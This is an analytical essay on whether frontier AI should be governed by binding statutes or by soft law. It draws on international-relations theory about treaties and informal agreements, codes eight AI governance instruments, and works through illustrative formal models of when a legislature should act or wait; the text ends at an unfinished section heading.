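# Binding Statute or Soft Law for Governing Frontier AI

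## What counts as statute and as soft law in frontier AI

Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and to the few companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. "General-purpose" means that a single model can write software, summarise a contract and answer a question about chemistry without separate engineering for each task. This breadth also creates the risks that worry governments, since a model that writes good software can help someone break into a computer network, and one that knows chemistry may help someone make a weapon. To address these risks, a legislature can pass a law that sets duties for the companies and penalties for ignoring them, or a government can use promises, guidelines and expert bodies that rely on the companies to cooperate. Many governments have done some of both, and researchers disagree about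 which does more good.

A binding statute, also called hard law, is a rule that a legislature passes to create legal duties, normally with a penalty for breach. Courts settle disputes over its meaning, and an official such as a regulator or an attorney general can bring a case against a company that breaks it. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025 (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which applies in every member state, are both statutes in this sense. An executive order from a US president, by contrast, instructs federal agencies and does not ordinarily create new duties for a private company unless a statute already gives the president that power.

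Soft law has a narrower and a wider meaning. *How soft law is used in AI governance*, a Brookings article by Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Gary Marchant, defines it narrowly as a programme that creates "substantial expectations" which the government cannot directly enforce. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* likewise limits the term to norms, principles and guidelines that do not bind. Political scientists often use it more widely, to include both rules or promises that are not legally binding and rules that bind on paper but are too vague to apply or have no enforcer. The wider meaning suits frontier AI better because it covers weak statutes as well as company promises.

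Almost anyone can make soft law. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, December 2026) reports that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles for responsible AI development. The Ditchley Foundation, a nonprofit that runs conferences, drafted them without any parliament's involvement after King Charles III invited the parties to a meeting in Scotland. A public promise like this, which no law requires, is called a voluntary commitment.

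Governments also set up soft-law institutions, which test, advise or set standards without legal power to compel. One is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It relies on voluntary agreements with AI companies to evaluate models before their public release, as described in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

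Gutierrez and Marchant's article also describes a database of 634 AI soft law programmes published between 2001 and 2019, the largest count up to that time. Public bodies created 36% of them, so soft law is not only an industry practice. About 30% publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing the programme, though mentioning a mechanism is easier than having one that works. The database gives a fair picture of what AI soft law usually looked like when governments turned to frontier models. It can't show how well the newer instruments work, because the data stop before companies made their first commitments on frontier models.

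### Obligation, precision and delegation

Calling a rule hard or soft hides a lot of variation. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) instead places rules on three scales: obligation, precision and delegation. Although the paper is mainly about treaties, its model of hard law is a US statute capping emissions of a particular pollutant. The statute binds everyone it covers, states an exact limit, and leaves courts and an agency to interpret and enforce it.

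Obligation is how binding a rule is. Someone who breaks a legal duty faces legal claims and remedies, while someone who breaks a promise faces criticism and political pressure. Abbott and colleagues rank unconditional duties as the most binding, followed by duties with escape clauses, duties only to "endeavor" to do something, and finally texts whose drafters expressly deny any intent to be bound.

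The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which six companies signed at the White House in September 2026, belongs at the bottom of the scale of obligation. President Trump described it as "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Two of its points, controls against hacking and the use of outside auditors, also appear in state and federal draft rules (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). A legislature could copy those points into a statute almost word for word, which would make the obligation strong without changing the content.

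Precision is how exactly a requirement is worded. Lawyers distinguish rules ("do not drive faster than 50 miles per hour") from standards ("do not drive recklessly"). Under a rule, the legislature decides in advance what is unacceptable, while under a standard, a court decides afterwards from the facts of each case. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, so it is easy to check whether the developer complied. The Joint Commitment calls for "robust internal controls", and two companies could both claim to have those while doing very different things.

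A vague rule can be stricter than a precise one, though. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour below their usual speed. A "drive slowly" sign would slow them down more than a 55-mile-per-hour limit would.

Delegation is the extent to which a third party may interpret, apply and add to a rule. It is highest when courts can bind both sides and lowest when there is only a forum for negotiation. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private organisation that oversees US brokers. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The brokers' regulator can write rules,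 impose fines and expel members, and federal law backs those powers. If AI companies founded a similar body by agreement alone, they would be delegating some real authority, but any member that disliked a ruling could leave.

A rule can score high on one of the three scales and low on another. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water is binding and quite precise, but it gives almost no authority to any outside body. The US Sherman Act, the main antitrust statute, has a vague ban on conspiracies "in restraint of trade", which courts have spent more than a century making precise. Abbott and colleagues regard vague rules with a strong interpreter as virtually equal to fully hard law, and they weight obligation most heavily, then delegation, then precision. That is one reason not to add up the three scores. Another is that, as *The Concept of International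 Delegation* notes, high precision may go with low delegation, since an exact text leaves an outside body less to decide.

### Eight instruments compared

*Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000), a companion paper, marks a strong level on each scale with a capital letter, a moderate level with a small letter and a weak level, which need not be zero, with a dash. The pollution statute is O, P, D. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord that its signatories expressly kept non-binding, is –, p, – because it was moderately precise and delegated little.

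The table applies the shorthand to eight instruments for frontier AI. The codes are judgements about each text and its legal status, and another coder might well place some of them one step higher or lower.

| Instrument | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| White House voluntary commitments, 2023 | –, –, – | Companies promised testing and information-sharing in general terms, with no outside judge |
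| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 2024 | –, p, – | Companies promised a specific document, a published safety framework, by a set date |
| A company's own safety framework | –, p, – | It names dangerous capabilities and responses, but the company writes, applies and can rewrite it |
| Review framework under US Executive Order 14409 | –, ?, d | Companies take part voluntarily; the government can examine models but has no legal power to compel; the rulebook is private |
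| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, 2026 | –, –, d | "Morally binding" only; broad wording; an outside auditor checks the controls |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2025 | –, P, d | Signing is optional; the measures are detailed; an EU office monitors signatories |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | O, p, D | Duties bind; some, such as mitigating "systemic risks", are standards; regulators can fine and courts can review |
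| California's SB 53, 2025 | O, P, D | Duties to publish and report have clear triggers and deadlines; the attorney general can sue |

The entry for Executive Order 14409 has a question mark because its text is not public, so outsiders cannot rate its precision. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported on the secrecy in August 2026, after the White House had called in the leading companies to clear up confusion about frontier AI regulation.

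The Joint Commitment's small d is the most generous mark in the table. The outside auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), and Abbott and colleagues put confidential monitoring near the low end of their scale. A stricter coder would enter a dash. Wheeler (2026) would probably agree, since he objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the pact lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

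SB 53 scores higher than the EU AI Act on precision because it is exact about what a company must publish and when it must report. The EU law requires more of companies and allows much larger fines, but the codes don't measure how demanding a rule is. Abbott and colleagues left stringency and compliance out of their definition so that researchers could ask separately whether harder rules change behaviour. SB 53 leaves most of the safety measures to the company, but it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. A California court can therefore hold those developers to a framework that counts as a bare promise in the third row, though the duty is only as precise as the company's own drafting.

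### When the form misleads

Japan's parliament passed its first AI law, the Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of AI-related Technology, in May 2025. It is formally a statute but contains no penalties. Businesses have a duty to cooperate with the government's AI policy, and where AI has infringed people's rights, the government can investigate and issue guidance or advice. In the shorthand, this is roughly o, –, d. Pasqua counts Japan among the countries that rely mainly on soft law, despite the act. A company that ignored the guidance would risk its reputation and perhaps its relations with ministries, much as it would by breaking a voluntary commitment.

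The American review framework is the opposite case. It has no legal force over companies, yet the smaller AI developers in Nolan's report were unhappy that Washington kept the rulebook private. They would have little reason to mind if they could safely ignore it. Their complaint suggests that they expect the framework to matter, though it doesn't prove that it changes what anyone builds. They have good reason to expect this, because the federal government buys AI systems, awards contracts and sets export rules, so a company has much to lose by displeasing it. Abbott and colleagues describe the same mechanism among international bodies, some of which enforce norms through their power to grant or refuse benefits. For example, the World Bank's internal policies on environmental impact become legally binding on a borrower once the Bank writes them into a loan agreement.

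A statute that backs soft law can also put pressure on companies. A company that declines to sign the EU code of practice must still meet its duties under the AI Act and show in some other way that it does. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business conduct, can treat some broken public promises as deception. This route may be weak at present. Duball noticed that the commission was missing when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of frontier models.

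Legal form still matters. An informal penalty depends on who is in office and what they want at the time, and a company can often bargain over it. A statutory penalty remains available until a legislature repeals it or a court strikes it down, though officials may choose not to use it.

Choosing between statute and soft law therefore means trading off flexibility, enforceability and credibility. Flexibility is how quickly and easily someone can change a rule when circumstances change. Enforceability is whether someone with the power to punish a breach can detect and punish it. Credibility is how far others can expect a company or government to keep a promise when doing so goes against its interests. A company can rewrite its safety framework in a week, which helps when a new model has an unexpected ability but gives rivals and the public less reason to rely on the framework. SB 53 is harder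 to change, because only the legislature can amend it, but easier to rely on. Delegation eases the trade-off somewhat, because a regulator with power to interpret a broadly worded statute can adjust its meaning without a new vote, although companies then know less about what the law will require of them.

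## Why governments choose soft or hard instruments

Most of the theory about this trade-off concerns agreements between countries. A government that wants something from another can propose a treaty, which binds both under international law, or settle for a joint statement, a memorandum or a spoken understanding. Scholars have asked for more than thirty years why governments so often choose the weaker option when the stronger one is available. Their answers help with frontier AI, but they rest on assumptions that hold between two states and only partly between a state and a company.

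### Speed, secrecy and easy revision

Charles Lipson, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, begins *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg, *International Law and International Relations*, 2007) by contrasting treaties with ordinary contracts. A court can make a firm pay for breaking a contract, but no court has that power over states, so an international agreement lasts only while each side gains more from keeping it than from dropping it.

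States still write treaties because a treaty puts their reputation at stake. A treaty is the most solemn promise a government can make, so breaking one damages its reputation more than departing from a communiqué, and future partners will be slower to trust it. Whether that threat prevents cheating depends on how much the government would gain immediately, how much it values later cooperation, and how badly the breach would hurt its reputation. Some breaches go unnoticed, and some governments have little reputation to lose. Lipson also points out that states use treaties to seal military alliances, although alliance treaties are least reliable when war is close. A government in danger cares much less about its reputation ten years later.

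A government stakes less of its reputation on an informal agreement, so the promise is weaker. Lipson lists four reasons governments may want one anyway: to avoid a formal and visible pledge, to avoid ratification, to keep the terms open to revision, or to reach agreement quickly. Ratification can be slow even for an uncontroversial treaty. The United States and Turkey signed an extradition treaty in June 1979, and it took effect only in January 1981. SALT II, a treaty to limit US and Soviet nuclear weapons, took seven years to negotiate, and the Senate never approved it. Both governments still kept to its limits on several kinds of long-range weapon for years, while each accused the other of violations.

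Informal agreements are also less visible. An agency can settle a matter with its foreign counterpart without involving the legislature or rival agencies, which shifts power towards the executive. But Lipson argues that agreements made without a ratification debate are easier to abandon, because the debate shows how much domestic support an agreement has and can build more.

Lipson's discussion of revision is the part most relevant to AI. Members of OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, set production quotas informally, even though the quotas are central to their economies, because the oil market changes quickly. Arms control treaties are formal and detailed because missiles take years to build and satellites can watch for them, so each side can predict what it will give up under a treaty over the next several years. On this account, the form of an agreement depends on how fast its subject changes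 and how easily others can check compliance, and much less on how important the subject is. The idea is plausible, but it had little support for a long time. Twenty years after Lipson's article, Koremenos (2011) knew of no systematic test of his insights.

### The price of a binding promise

Abbott and Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, treat the choice as a problem of writing contracts. A state gains most from hard law when cooperation would bring large benefits but the other side has a strong temptation to cheat, because a binding rule discourages cheating. If parliaments also write the rule into domestic law, citizens and companies can use it to press their own government to comply. Hard law also makes later bargaining easier, because a court or standing committee can fill the gaps that any agreement leaves without a new round of negotiation. Members of the World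 Trade Organization created its committees and dispute panels partly for this reason.

To get these benefits, governments must accept some drawbacks at the start. They bargain longer over words that will bind them, and they may fix a rule before they understand the facts. They may also lose control over a sensitive matter, which Abbott and Snidal call a sovereignty cost. Soft law reduces all of these drawbacks, and a government can soften just the part of an agreement that worries it. It can ask for vague wording if it is unsure of the facts, or refuse a tribunal if it distrusts outside judges. In *Hard vs. Soft Law*, Shaffer and Pollack (2010) summarise the argument that agreement becomes harder with more parties, uncertainty about the facts, trouble with ratification, political controversy and an uneven split of the gains.

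Governments face two kinds of uncertainty. If they know the odds of each outcome, they can write a detailed agreement with terms for renegotiating it. If nobody can estimate the odds, a government that dislikes the unknown may prefer an incomplete agreement even if a complete one would cost nothing to write. Frontier AI looks more like the second case, since developers often learn what a model can do only after training it.

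Soft law can also develop into hard law, a process known as hardening. Abbott and Snidal describe several routes. States may sign a broad framework and add detail later, start with a few members and admit more, or turn a non-binding text into a binding one. But they insist that soft law is often the better choice in its own right. Chatham House's *Influence of soft law grows in international governance* (2021) agrees that soft law takes less effort to decide on and lets companies and campaign groups take part, but warns that states can use it to avoid obligations on important subjects. It lists economic competition and some matters of international security among the areas that need hard law, and frontier AI touches on both.

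### When a breach costs both sides

Law professors Guzman and Meyer (2010) think these accounts don't explain why states often agree on terms and then declare them non-binding. Contract theory assumes that two parties will find the terms that give them the largest joint gain and make them binding, so that each can rely on the other. In *International Soft Law*, they remark that it would be surprising to see General Motors sign an unenforceable agreement with its major suppliers.

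They reject the idea that risk aversion leads states to choose soft law. Soft law makes it easier for a state to escape its own promise, but also for other states to escape theirs, so the total risk may go up. A state also has thousands of legal commitments on different subjects, so it can worry less about the risk in each one, as an investor with many different shares can. They also doubt that ratification explains much. Many governments control their parliaments or face no parliament with real power, and a US president can make binding agreements without the Senate's two-thirds vote.

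Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations of their own. The simplest, which they consider the least significant, is coordination, where all that matters is that everyone follows the same rule. For example, the maritime authorities of 27 countries use a non-binding memorandum to inspect ships in the same way. Once they have agreed on a method, no authority gains by using another, so a treaty would not improve compliance. A soft agreement is also slightly easier to make because lower-ranking officials can conclude it.

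Governments put more weight on avoiding losses than companies do. When a company breaks a contract and pays damages, the other side receives what the company loses. When a state breaks a treaty, its reputation with other governments suffers, but its treaty partner doesn't gain what it loses. If Russia broke an arms control treaty with the United States, for example, Russia would find later agreements harder to reach, and the United States would be no richer. Retaliation, such as raising tariffs, hurts both sides.

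From this they derive a choice between two effects. In some situations the parties would comply whether their agreement was soft or hard, so the form makes no difference. In others only a treaty would secure compliance, which counts in favour of hard law. There are also situations in which one side would break even a treaty, and then the treaty only makes the damage worse. Let *p* be the chance that a treaty would prevent a breach that soft law would not, and *G* the joint gain from preventing it. Let *q* be the chance of a breach that happens regardless, and *L* the extra joint loss when the broken promise was a treaty. Hard law is the better choice when

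*pG* > *qL*.

The formula implies, somewhat oddly, that parties may sensibly choose a weaker promise because they expect to break it. Guzman earlier used similar reasoning in *The Design of International Agreements* to explain why states leave monitoring and dispute settlement out of their agreements.

### Changing a rule by breaking it

Guzman and Meyer's third explanation is that soft law is flexible because a state can depart from it with little penalty. Some states do so quietly, hoping that the others will go on complying, while others do so openly, hoping that everyone will accept a new version of the rule. Contrary to a common claim, Guzman and Meyer argue that soft law is not much easier to amend formally, because a group that needs unanimity to change a treaty may need it to change a guideline too.

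Their main example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 45 countries that set non-binding guidelines for nuclear exports. The guidelines prohibited civilian nuclear trade with India. In 2005 and 2006 the United States negotiated a deal with India without first asking the group, and in September 2008 the group gave way and changed its rules. The authors call this the delegation theory, because the members in effect leave revision to whichever state cares most. They expect soft law when states are unsure that today's rule will suit tomorrow, when they doubt that they could renegotiate it, and when one state or a small group can lead the rest to a new rule. Without such a leader, each state might adopt its own preferred version and cooperation could collapse, but even with one, the new rule may suit only the leader.

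Their last explanation is that states that cannot agree on detailed duties may agree on a vague treaty and give a tribunal power to interpret it. For example, in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice ruled that a country may use force to defend an ally only after an armed attack on that ally. The ruling bound only those two countries, yet lawyers now widely treat it as part of the law of self-defence. Guzman and Meyer regard such rulings as soft law. Governments that want stricter rules can get them this way even when other governments would never have signed them, but they give up control over what the tribunal decides.

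### Trading legal form against content

Raustiala, a law professor, objects to the idea of a scale from soft to hard. In *Form and Substance in International Agreements* (2005), he treats legal force as a yes-or-no matter, separate from an agreement's depth (how far it makes a state change its policy) and structure (its arrangements for monitoring and responding to breaches), which both vary by degree. A binding treaty may be shallow. For example, the nuclear arms treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2002 put into binding form the cuts that Presidents Bush and Putin had already announced.

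Governments can trade legal form, strictness of duties and monitoring against one another. A government that accepts a binding agreement can ask for easier duties or weaker monitoring to protect itself, and one that signs only a pledge can promise more. Raustiala argues that domestic campaign groups usually demand binding agreements, because they think these change behaviour more and because such agreements give the groups more openings to influence policy. The result may be a binding agreement with weak content. Guzman and Meyer accept that soft law often changes behaviour more as a result, but they doubt that experienced campaigners would keep demanding binding agreements if doing so weakened the content.

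This trade-off also makes compliance rates hard to interpret. In another article in Simmons and Steinberg's collection, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue that states have a good record of keeping treaties largely because many treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway. A high rate of compliance with a soft or hard rule is therefore weak evidence of the rule's effect unless we know what the parties would have done without it.

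### When rules compete

The theories so far assume that the parties want roughly the same thing and need only a good way to get it. Shaffer and Pollack think legal scholars make this assumption too readily. They cite a count by Richard McAdams, who found more than 3,000 law articles that mentioned the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players want cooperation but each is tempted to cheat. Only 75 mentioned the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to coordinate but disagree about which arrangement to adopt. Regulators in two large markets often face the second problem, because each would like the other to adopt its standards and bear the cost of changing.

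Most writers see hard and soft law as alternatives or as complements, with soft texts helping to bring about treaties or filling in their details. Shaffer and Pollack add that governments use them against each other. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food, in which each side promoted the international rules and forums that favoured its own policy. They expect hard and soft law to reinforce each other when powerful states agree, and to work against each other when powerful states disagree and each can take its case to a different body. Weaker states that dislike a settlement will usually use soft law to undermine it, because they lack the votes or market power to secure a treaty.

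Such contests also change the instruments. Negotiators who expect a guideline to carry weight in a legal dispute will bargain over it as hard as they would over a treaty, and the guideline loses the informality that made it attractive. The meaning of a binding rule becomes less certain when a rival text supports a different reading of it.

Other scholars also emphasise power. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, criticises the view that states choose informal bodies simply because such bodies solve certain problems better. Koremenos quotes the legal scholar Jacob Cogan, who sees informal agreements as a way to adjust authority to differences in power that governments cannot formally acknowledge. A strong state may prefer an informal arrangement because it will dominate there, regardless of how well the arrangement solves the problem.

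### From states to companies

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, while a statute binds a company whether it agrees or not. This removes one of the main reasons for soft law, because a government need not dilute a rule to get a company's consent and gives up no sovereignty by regulating a firm in its own territory. Raustiala's trade-off between binding force, demanding rules and close monitoring should also weaken, since a legislature can in principle provide all three. If AI statutes turn out to demand little, the likely reason is that companies have influence over legislators, since the law gives companies no veto.

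Even a binding statute depends partly on developers' consent. Regulators depend on developers for knowledge about their models, and a company can threaten to withhold a product from a market or to build elsewhere. A country may be unable to enforce its statute against a developer with no offices, staff or customers there.

Loss avoidance is also a much weaker argument for soft law here, because a fine only moves money from the company to the treasury. *L* in the formula is therefore close to zero, and hard law comes out ahead whenever it would prevent any breaches. A few losses remain that nobody recovers. Both sides pay lawyers, an order to withdraw a model hurts its users as well as its owner, and a vague law may lead a company to abandon something harmless. These losses are reasons to design penalties carefully, but much weaker reasons to have none.

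Guzman and Meyer ask what is best for the parties to an agreement, which is another problem with applying their theory to frontier AI. The people a dangerous model might harm are not parties to a commitment between an AI company and a government, still less to one among companies. An arrangement could maximise the signatories' joint gain and leave the public with most of the risk.

The delegation theory transfers poorly to frontier AI, although its conditions seem to fit. The right rules are uncertain, legislatures are slow to revise them, and a few companies are prominent enough for others to follow. But the leader who rewrites a soft rule would be one of the companies the rule is meant to restrain. A company can loosen its own safety framework without anyone's agreement, whereas the United States had to persuade 44 other governments when it wanted to trade with India.

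Risk aversion explains the preferences of companies more convincingly than those of governments. A state can spread its risk over thousands of commitments, but a frontier developer may depend on a handful of models, and one adverse ruling could block its main product. This helps explain why companies would prefer soft law, but it gives a government no reason to agree with them.

Lipson's point about reputation applies to companies with little change. Customers, investors and officials can all punish a company that breaks its word, but a company in a close race has strong reasons to value the next few months above its long-term reputation. His point about secrecy also carries over, and the US government's private rulebook for reviewing frontier models is consistent with it.

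One argument for soft law is uncertainty. A legislature that cannot tell which tests will matter in two years risks requiring the wrong ones. Delegating the details to a regulator reduces that risk, but only if the legislature trusts the regulator and can agree to create one.

The other is the difficulty of reaching agreement, which for domestic law arises within the legislature rather than between states. A US bill must pass both chambers of Congress, usually with 60 votes in the Senate, and then avoid or survive a presidential veto. Guzman and Meyer could dismiss ratification as a minor obstacle because presidents have other ways to make binding international agreements. A president who wants to place new duties on a company generally has no such alternative and must either get a statute passed or ask the company for a voluntary commitment. The argument is therefore stronger for domestic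 AI rules than for treaties, at least in the United States. It explains much less in a country like Britain, where a government with a secure majority can usually pass the laws it wants.

Shaffer and Pollack's account applies best to relations between governments that regulate the same companies. The US federal government can disagree about the rules with US states or with the EU. A politician who dislikes a state's AI statute might promote a voluntary national framework as a reason for Congress to preempt, or override, state laws on the subject.

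### Agreements between governments

The theories apply directly when governments make promises to each other about AI. No court can compel them, each must consent, and a breach may leave everyone worse off. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised the risks of frontier AI without accepting legal duties. This resembles the G7 and similar groups, which Vabulas (2011) classes as informal intergovernmental organisations because they rest on no treaty or have no permanent secretariat. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is binding but gives each country considerable choice about how to apply it to private companies. This looks like the trade Raustiala describes, in which states accept a binding form in exchange for less demanding content.

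Lipson's comparison of oil and missiles suggests that, in any strict AI treaty, governments could agree on and check limits on computing equipment more easily than limits on what models can do. A model's abilities change within months, and outsiders cannot easily observe them. Large data centres are more like missile silos because they take a long time to build and use a great deal of electricity.

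### Five predictions

These arguments lead to predictions that the record on frontier AI could bear out or contradict.

1. Governments that control their legislature will pass binding rules for frontier AI sooner than governments that do not. Where control is divided, the executive will turn to voluntary commitments and testing agreements. The cost of agreement would be a poor explanation if governments with secure majorities held back just as often.

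2. Early statutes will fix duties that age slowly, such as publishing a safety framework or reporting an incident, and will leave tests and danger thresholds to codes, regulators or the companies. A statute that named specific tests and stayed useful through several generations of models would count against this.

3. Companies will keep promises that cost them little, such as using a common reporting format, and will weaken promises that would delay a release while a rival is close. The clearest counterexample would be a company that held back a profitable model for a long time because of a voluntary promise, with competitors ahead of it and no law in prospect.

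4. If Raustiala's trade carries over to companies, binding rules will demand less, or monitor less, than voluntary texts on the same subject. Statutes that demand more would suggest that it does not carry over, probably because a legislature does not need the companies' consent.

5. Where the main governments agree on aims, the content of soft instruments will reappear in later statutes. Where they disagree, officials will use soft instruments to delay, weaken or replace one another's laws. The prediction fails if soft rules harden into statute about as often in both situations.

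## Formal models of waiting, threatened laws and credible promises

Those predictions depend on how slowly a legislature amends a rule, how likely a bill is to pass, and how much a company gains by breaking its word. Three simple models show how much each matters. The dollar amounts and probabilities below are invented for illustration unless credited to a source.

### Acting now or waiting

Legislators can pass a statute on frontier AI now or wait until they know more. Waiting allows some harm that the statute would have prevented, but acting now risks a bad rule that stays in force for years.

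Let *h* be the harm per year that a statute can be expected to prevent, allowing for the chance that it doesn't work, and let *T* be the delay in years. Let *w*₀ be the chance that a rule written today is badly wrong, and *w*₁ the same chance for a rule written after the delay. A wrong rule costs *c* per year, and the legislature needs *A* years to amend it. Acting now is better when

*hT* > (*w*₀ − *w*₁)*cA*.

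Legislators should wait if the harm during the delay is smaller than what they save by learning first. Suppose that a statute would prevent $100 million of harm a year and that the delay is two years, so waiting costs $200 million. Suppose also that learning cuts the chance of a wrong rule from 50% to 20%, that a wrong rule costs $200 million a year, and that amending it takes three years. Learning first saves 0.3 × $200 million × 3, or $180 million, so acting now is slightly better. The two options break even at $90 million of harm a year. If an amendment took five years, the saving would be $300 million and legislators should wait.

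The case for waiting is therefore only as strong as the claim that laws are slow to change. In *Dynamic Rulemaking*, Wagner, West and colleagues counted 462 revisions to 183 original rules at three US agencies, although scholars had generally assumed that agencies seldom revise a finished rule. The count covers agency rules, not Acts of Congress, so it supports a low value of *A* only where a statute leaves the details to a regulator.

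Waiting also has a political drawback that the formula omits. David Collingridge, who wrote *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), argued that society can easily control a technology while it is new but doesn't yet know what to control. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) quotes him: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time the need is clear, change is slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the later difficulty to groups that have grown up around the technology and want it to continue.

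Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI companies become powerful enough during the two years to block any law, and that the law would have been worth $1 billion over its lifetime. Waiting then has an additional expected cost of $200 million, which is enough to reverse the result even when an amendment takes five years. According to Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Collingridge wanted societies to prefer technologies whose errors they can correct and to keep several options open, rather than simply regulate early.

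### Which mistake can be undone

Economists have a precise version of the advice to keep options open. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the argument that he and Kenneth Arrow published in 1974. An owner can preserve or develop a piece of land, now or in a second period. Nobody can undo development, and the owner will learn the future value of each use at the start of the second period. Let *B*(0) be the second-period value of preserved land and *B*(1) that of developed land, and let E stand for the expected value. The option to decide later is worth

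E[max{*B*(0), *B*(1)}] − max{E[*B*(0)], E[*B*(1)]}.

For example, suppose preserved land is worth $10 million for certain, and developed land is equally likely to be worth $16 million or nothing. Development is worth $8 million on average, so an owner who must choose today preserves the land. An owner who can wait to learn what developed land is worth gets $16 million half the time and $10 million otherwise, an average of $13 million. The option to wait is therefore worth $3 million. It can never be worth less than zero, because an owner can always ignore what they learn.

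*The Value of Waiting in Lawmaking* (Parisi, Fon and Ghei, 2001) treats a law as an investment whose costs the legislature cannot recover if the law fails. This reasoning favours whichever choice can be reversed, so both sides of the AI debate can use it. According to Fagan and Khan, a later version of the model favours delay only when lawmaking costs are sunk, the legal environment is growing more certain, the rule becomes more valuable with time, and its immediate benefits are small. The legal environment for frontier AI may well not be growing more certain, and people who expect serious accidents soon would deny that the immediate benefits are small. Supporters of early rules can also reply that development is the irreversible choice, since a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, cannot recall the copies.

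Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, includes both kinds of irreversibility, unrecoverable policy costs and lasting environmental damage, in one calculation. In his hypothetical example, a government can adopt a pollution policy today or decide in ten years. The policy has an unrecoverable cost of $2 billion. Each ton of pollution does $20 of damage a year now and, after ten years, will do either $10 or $30, with equal probability. An ordinary cost-benefit test favours adopting the policy now, with a net gain of $0.5 billion. But waiting is better, because acting now has an opportunity cost of $1.330 billion and an opportunity benefit of only $1.243 billion. When Pindyck makes the pollution disperse at 1% a year instead of 2%, so that the damage is harder to reverse, the benefit rises to $1.492 billion and the government should act at once.

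Pindyck also widens the range of possible damage to $0 or $40 while keeping the same average. The advantage of waiting rises from $0.087 billion to $0.506 billion. The increase comes entirely from the good outcome, where waiting saves the government from spending $2 billion on a harmless pollutant. If the news is bad, the government can still adopt the policy in year ten.

The worst AI accidents might not allow that second chance. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes a 1911 dam collapse that killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law. If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one could pass a law afterward. The model can include such a risk by adding *rD* to *h*, where *r* is the yearly chance of an irreversible accident that the statute would prevent and *D* is the loss. A chance of 1 in 1,000 and a loss of $100 billion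 add $100 million a year. That doubles the cost of the two-year delay to $400 million, and acting now is still better even if an amendment takes five years. The result depends heavily on *r*, which nobody can measure well.

### Faster progress

Faster AI progress raises *h*, because more capable models can do more damage during the delay. It also raises *w*₀, because a rule that names today's tests goes out of date sooner. Suppose that in the first example, with no irreversible accident and a three-year amendment, *h* doubles to $200 million and the chance that today's rule is wrong rises to 90%, while the chance after two years of learning stays at 20%. Waiting then causes $400 million in harm and saves $420 million, so legislators should wait, but only by a margin of $20 million.

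But fast progress can also make the lessons of the delay obsolete. If a rule written two years later would still have a 70% chance of being wrong, the saving drops to $120 million and acting now is much better. Those who favour waiting must therefore show both that the facts are uncertain and that the uncertainty will shrink by the time the legislature votes. In climate modelling, *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) similarly finds that waiting can be best when scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, and that early action is better when learning is slow and tipping points are close.

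A legislature also has options between passing a full statute and doing nothing. It can learn from a law after passing it, as well as beforehand, a possibility that Parisi and colleagues add to their basic model. A duty to report incidents, for example, would give regulators information they would not get by waiting. Voluntary commitments may also help, and Wildeford argues that companies can show whether a safety practice works before a law requires it.

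Regulators can also slow the technology down while everyone learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by doing, which comes from scaling up a technology, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Scaling up is risky because nobody can reverse it, but waiting delays the benefits. They prove that a cap on how far a company may scale up in each period, adjusted as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result when a regulator doesn't know how the company learns or exactly what it wants. It is also the only such policy that a regulator would still want to follow later even if it hadn't committed to it in advance. The proof assumes a single company and a measurable level of technology, and neither assumption holds for frontier AI.

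The waiting formula adds up gains and losses as if they fell on the same people, though a wrong rule mostly hurts developers and their customers, while a missing rule may hurt third parties. It also treats the legislature as one careful planner, so it can show when a law would be worth passing but not whether one will pass.

### Bargaining under the threat of a law

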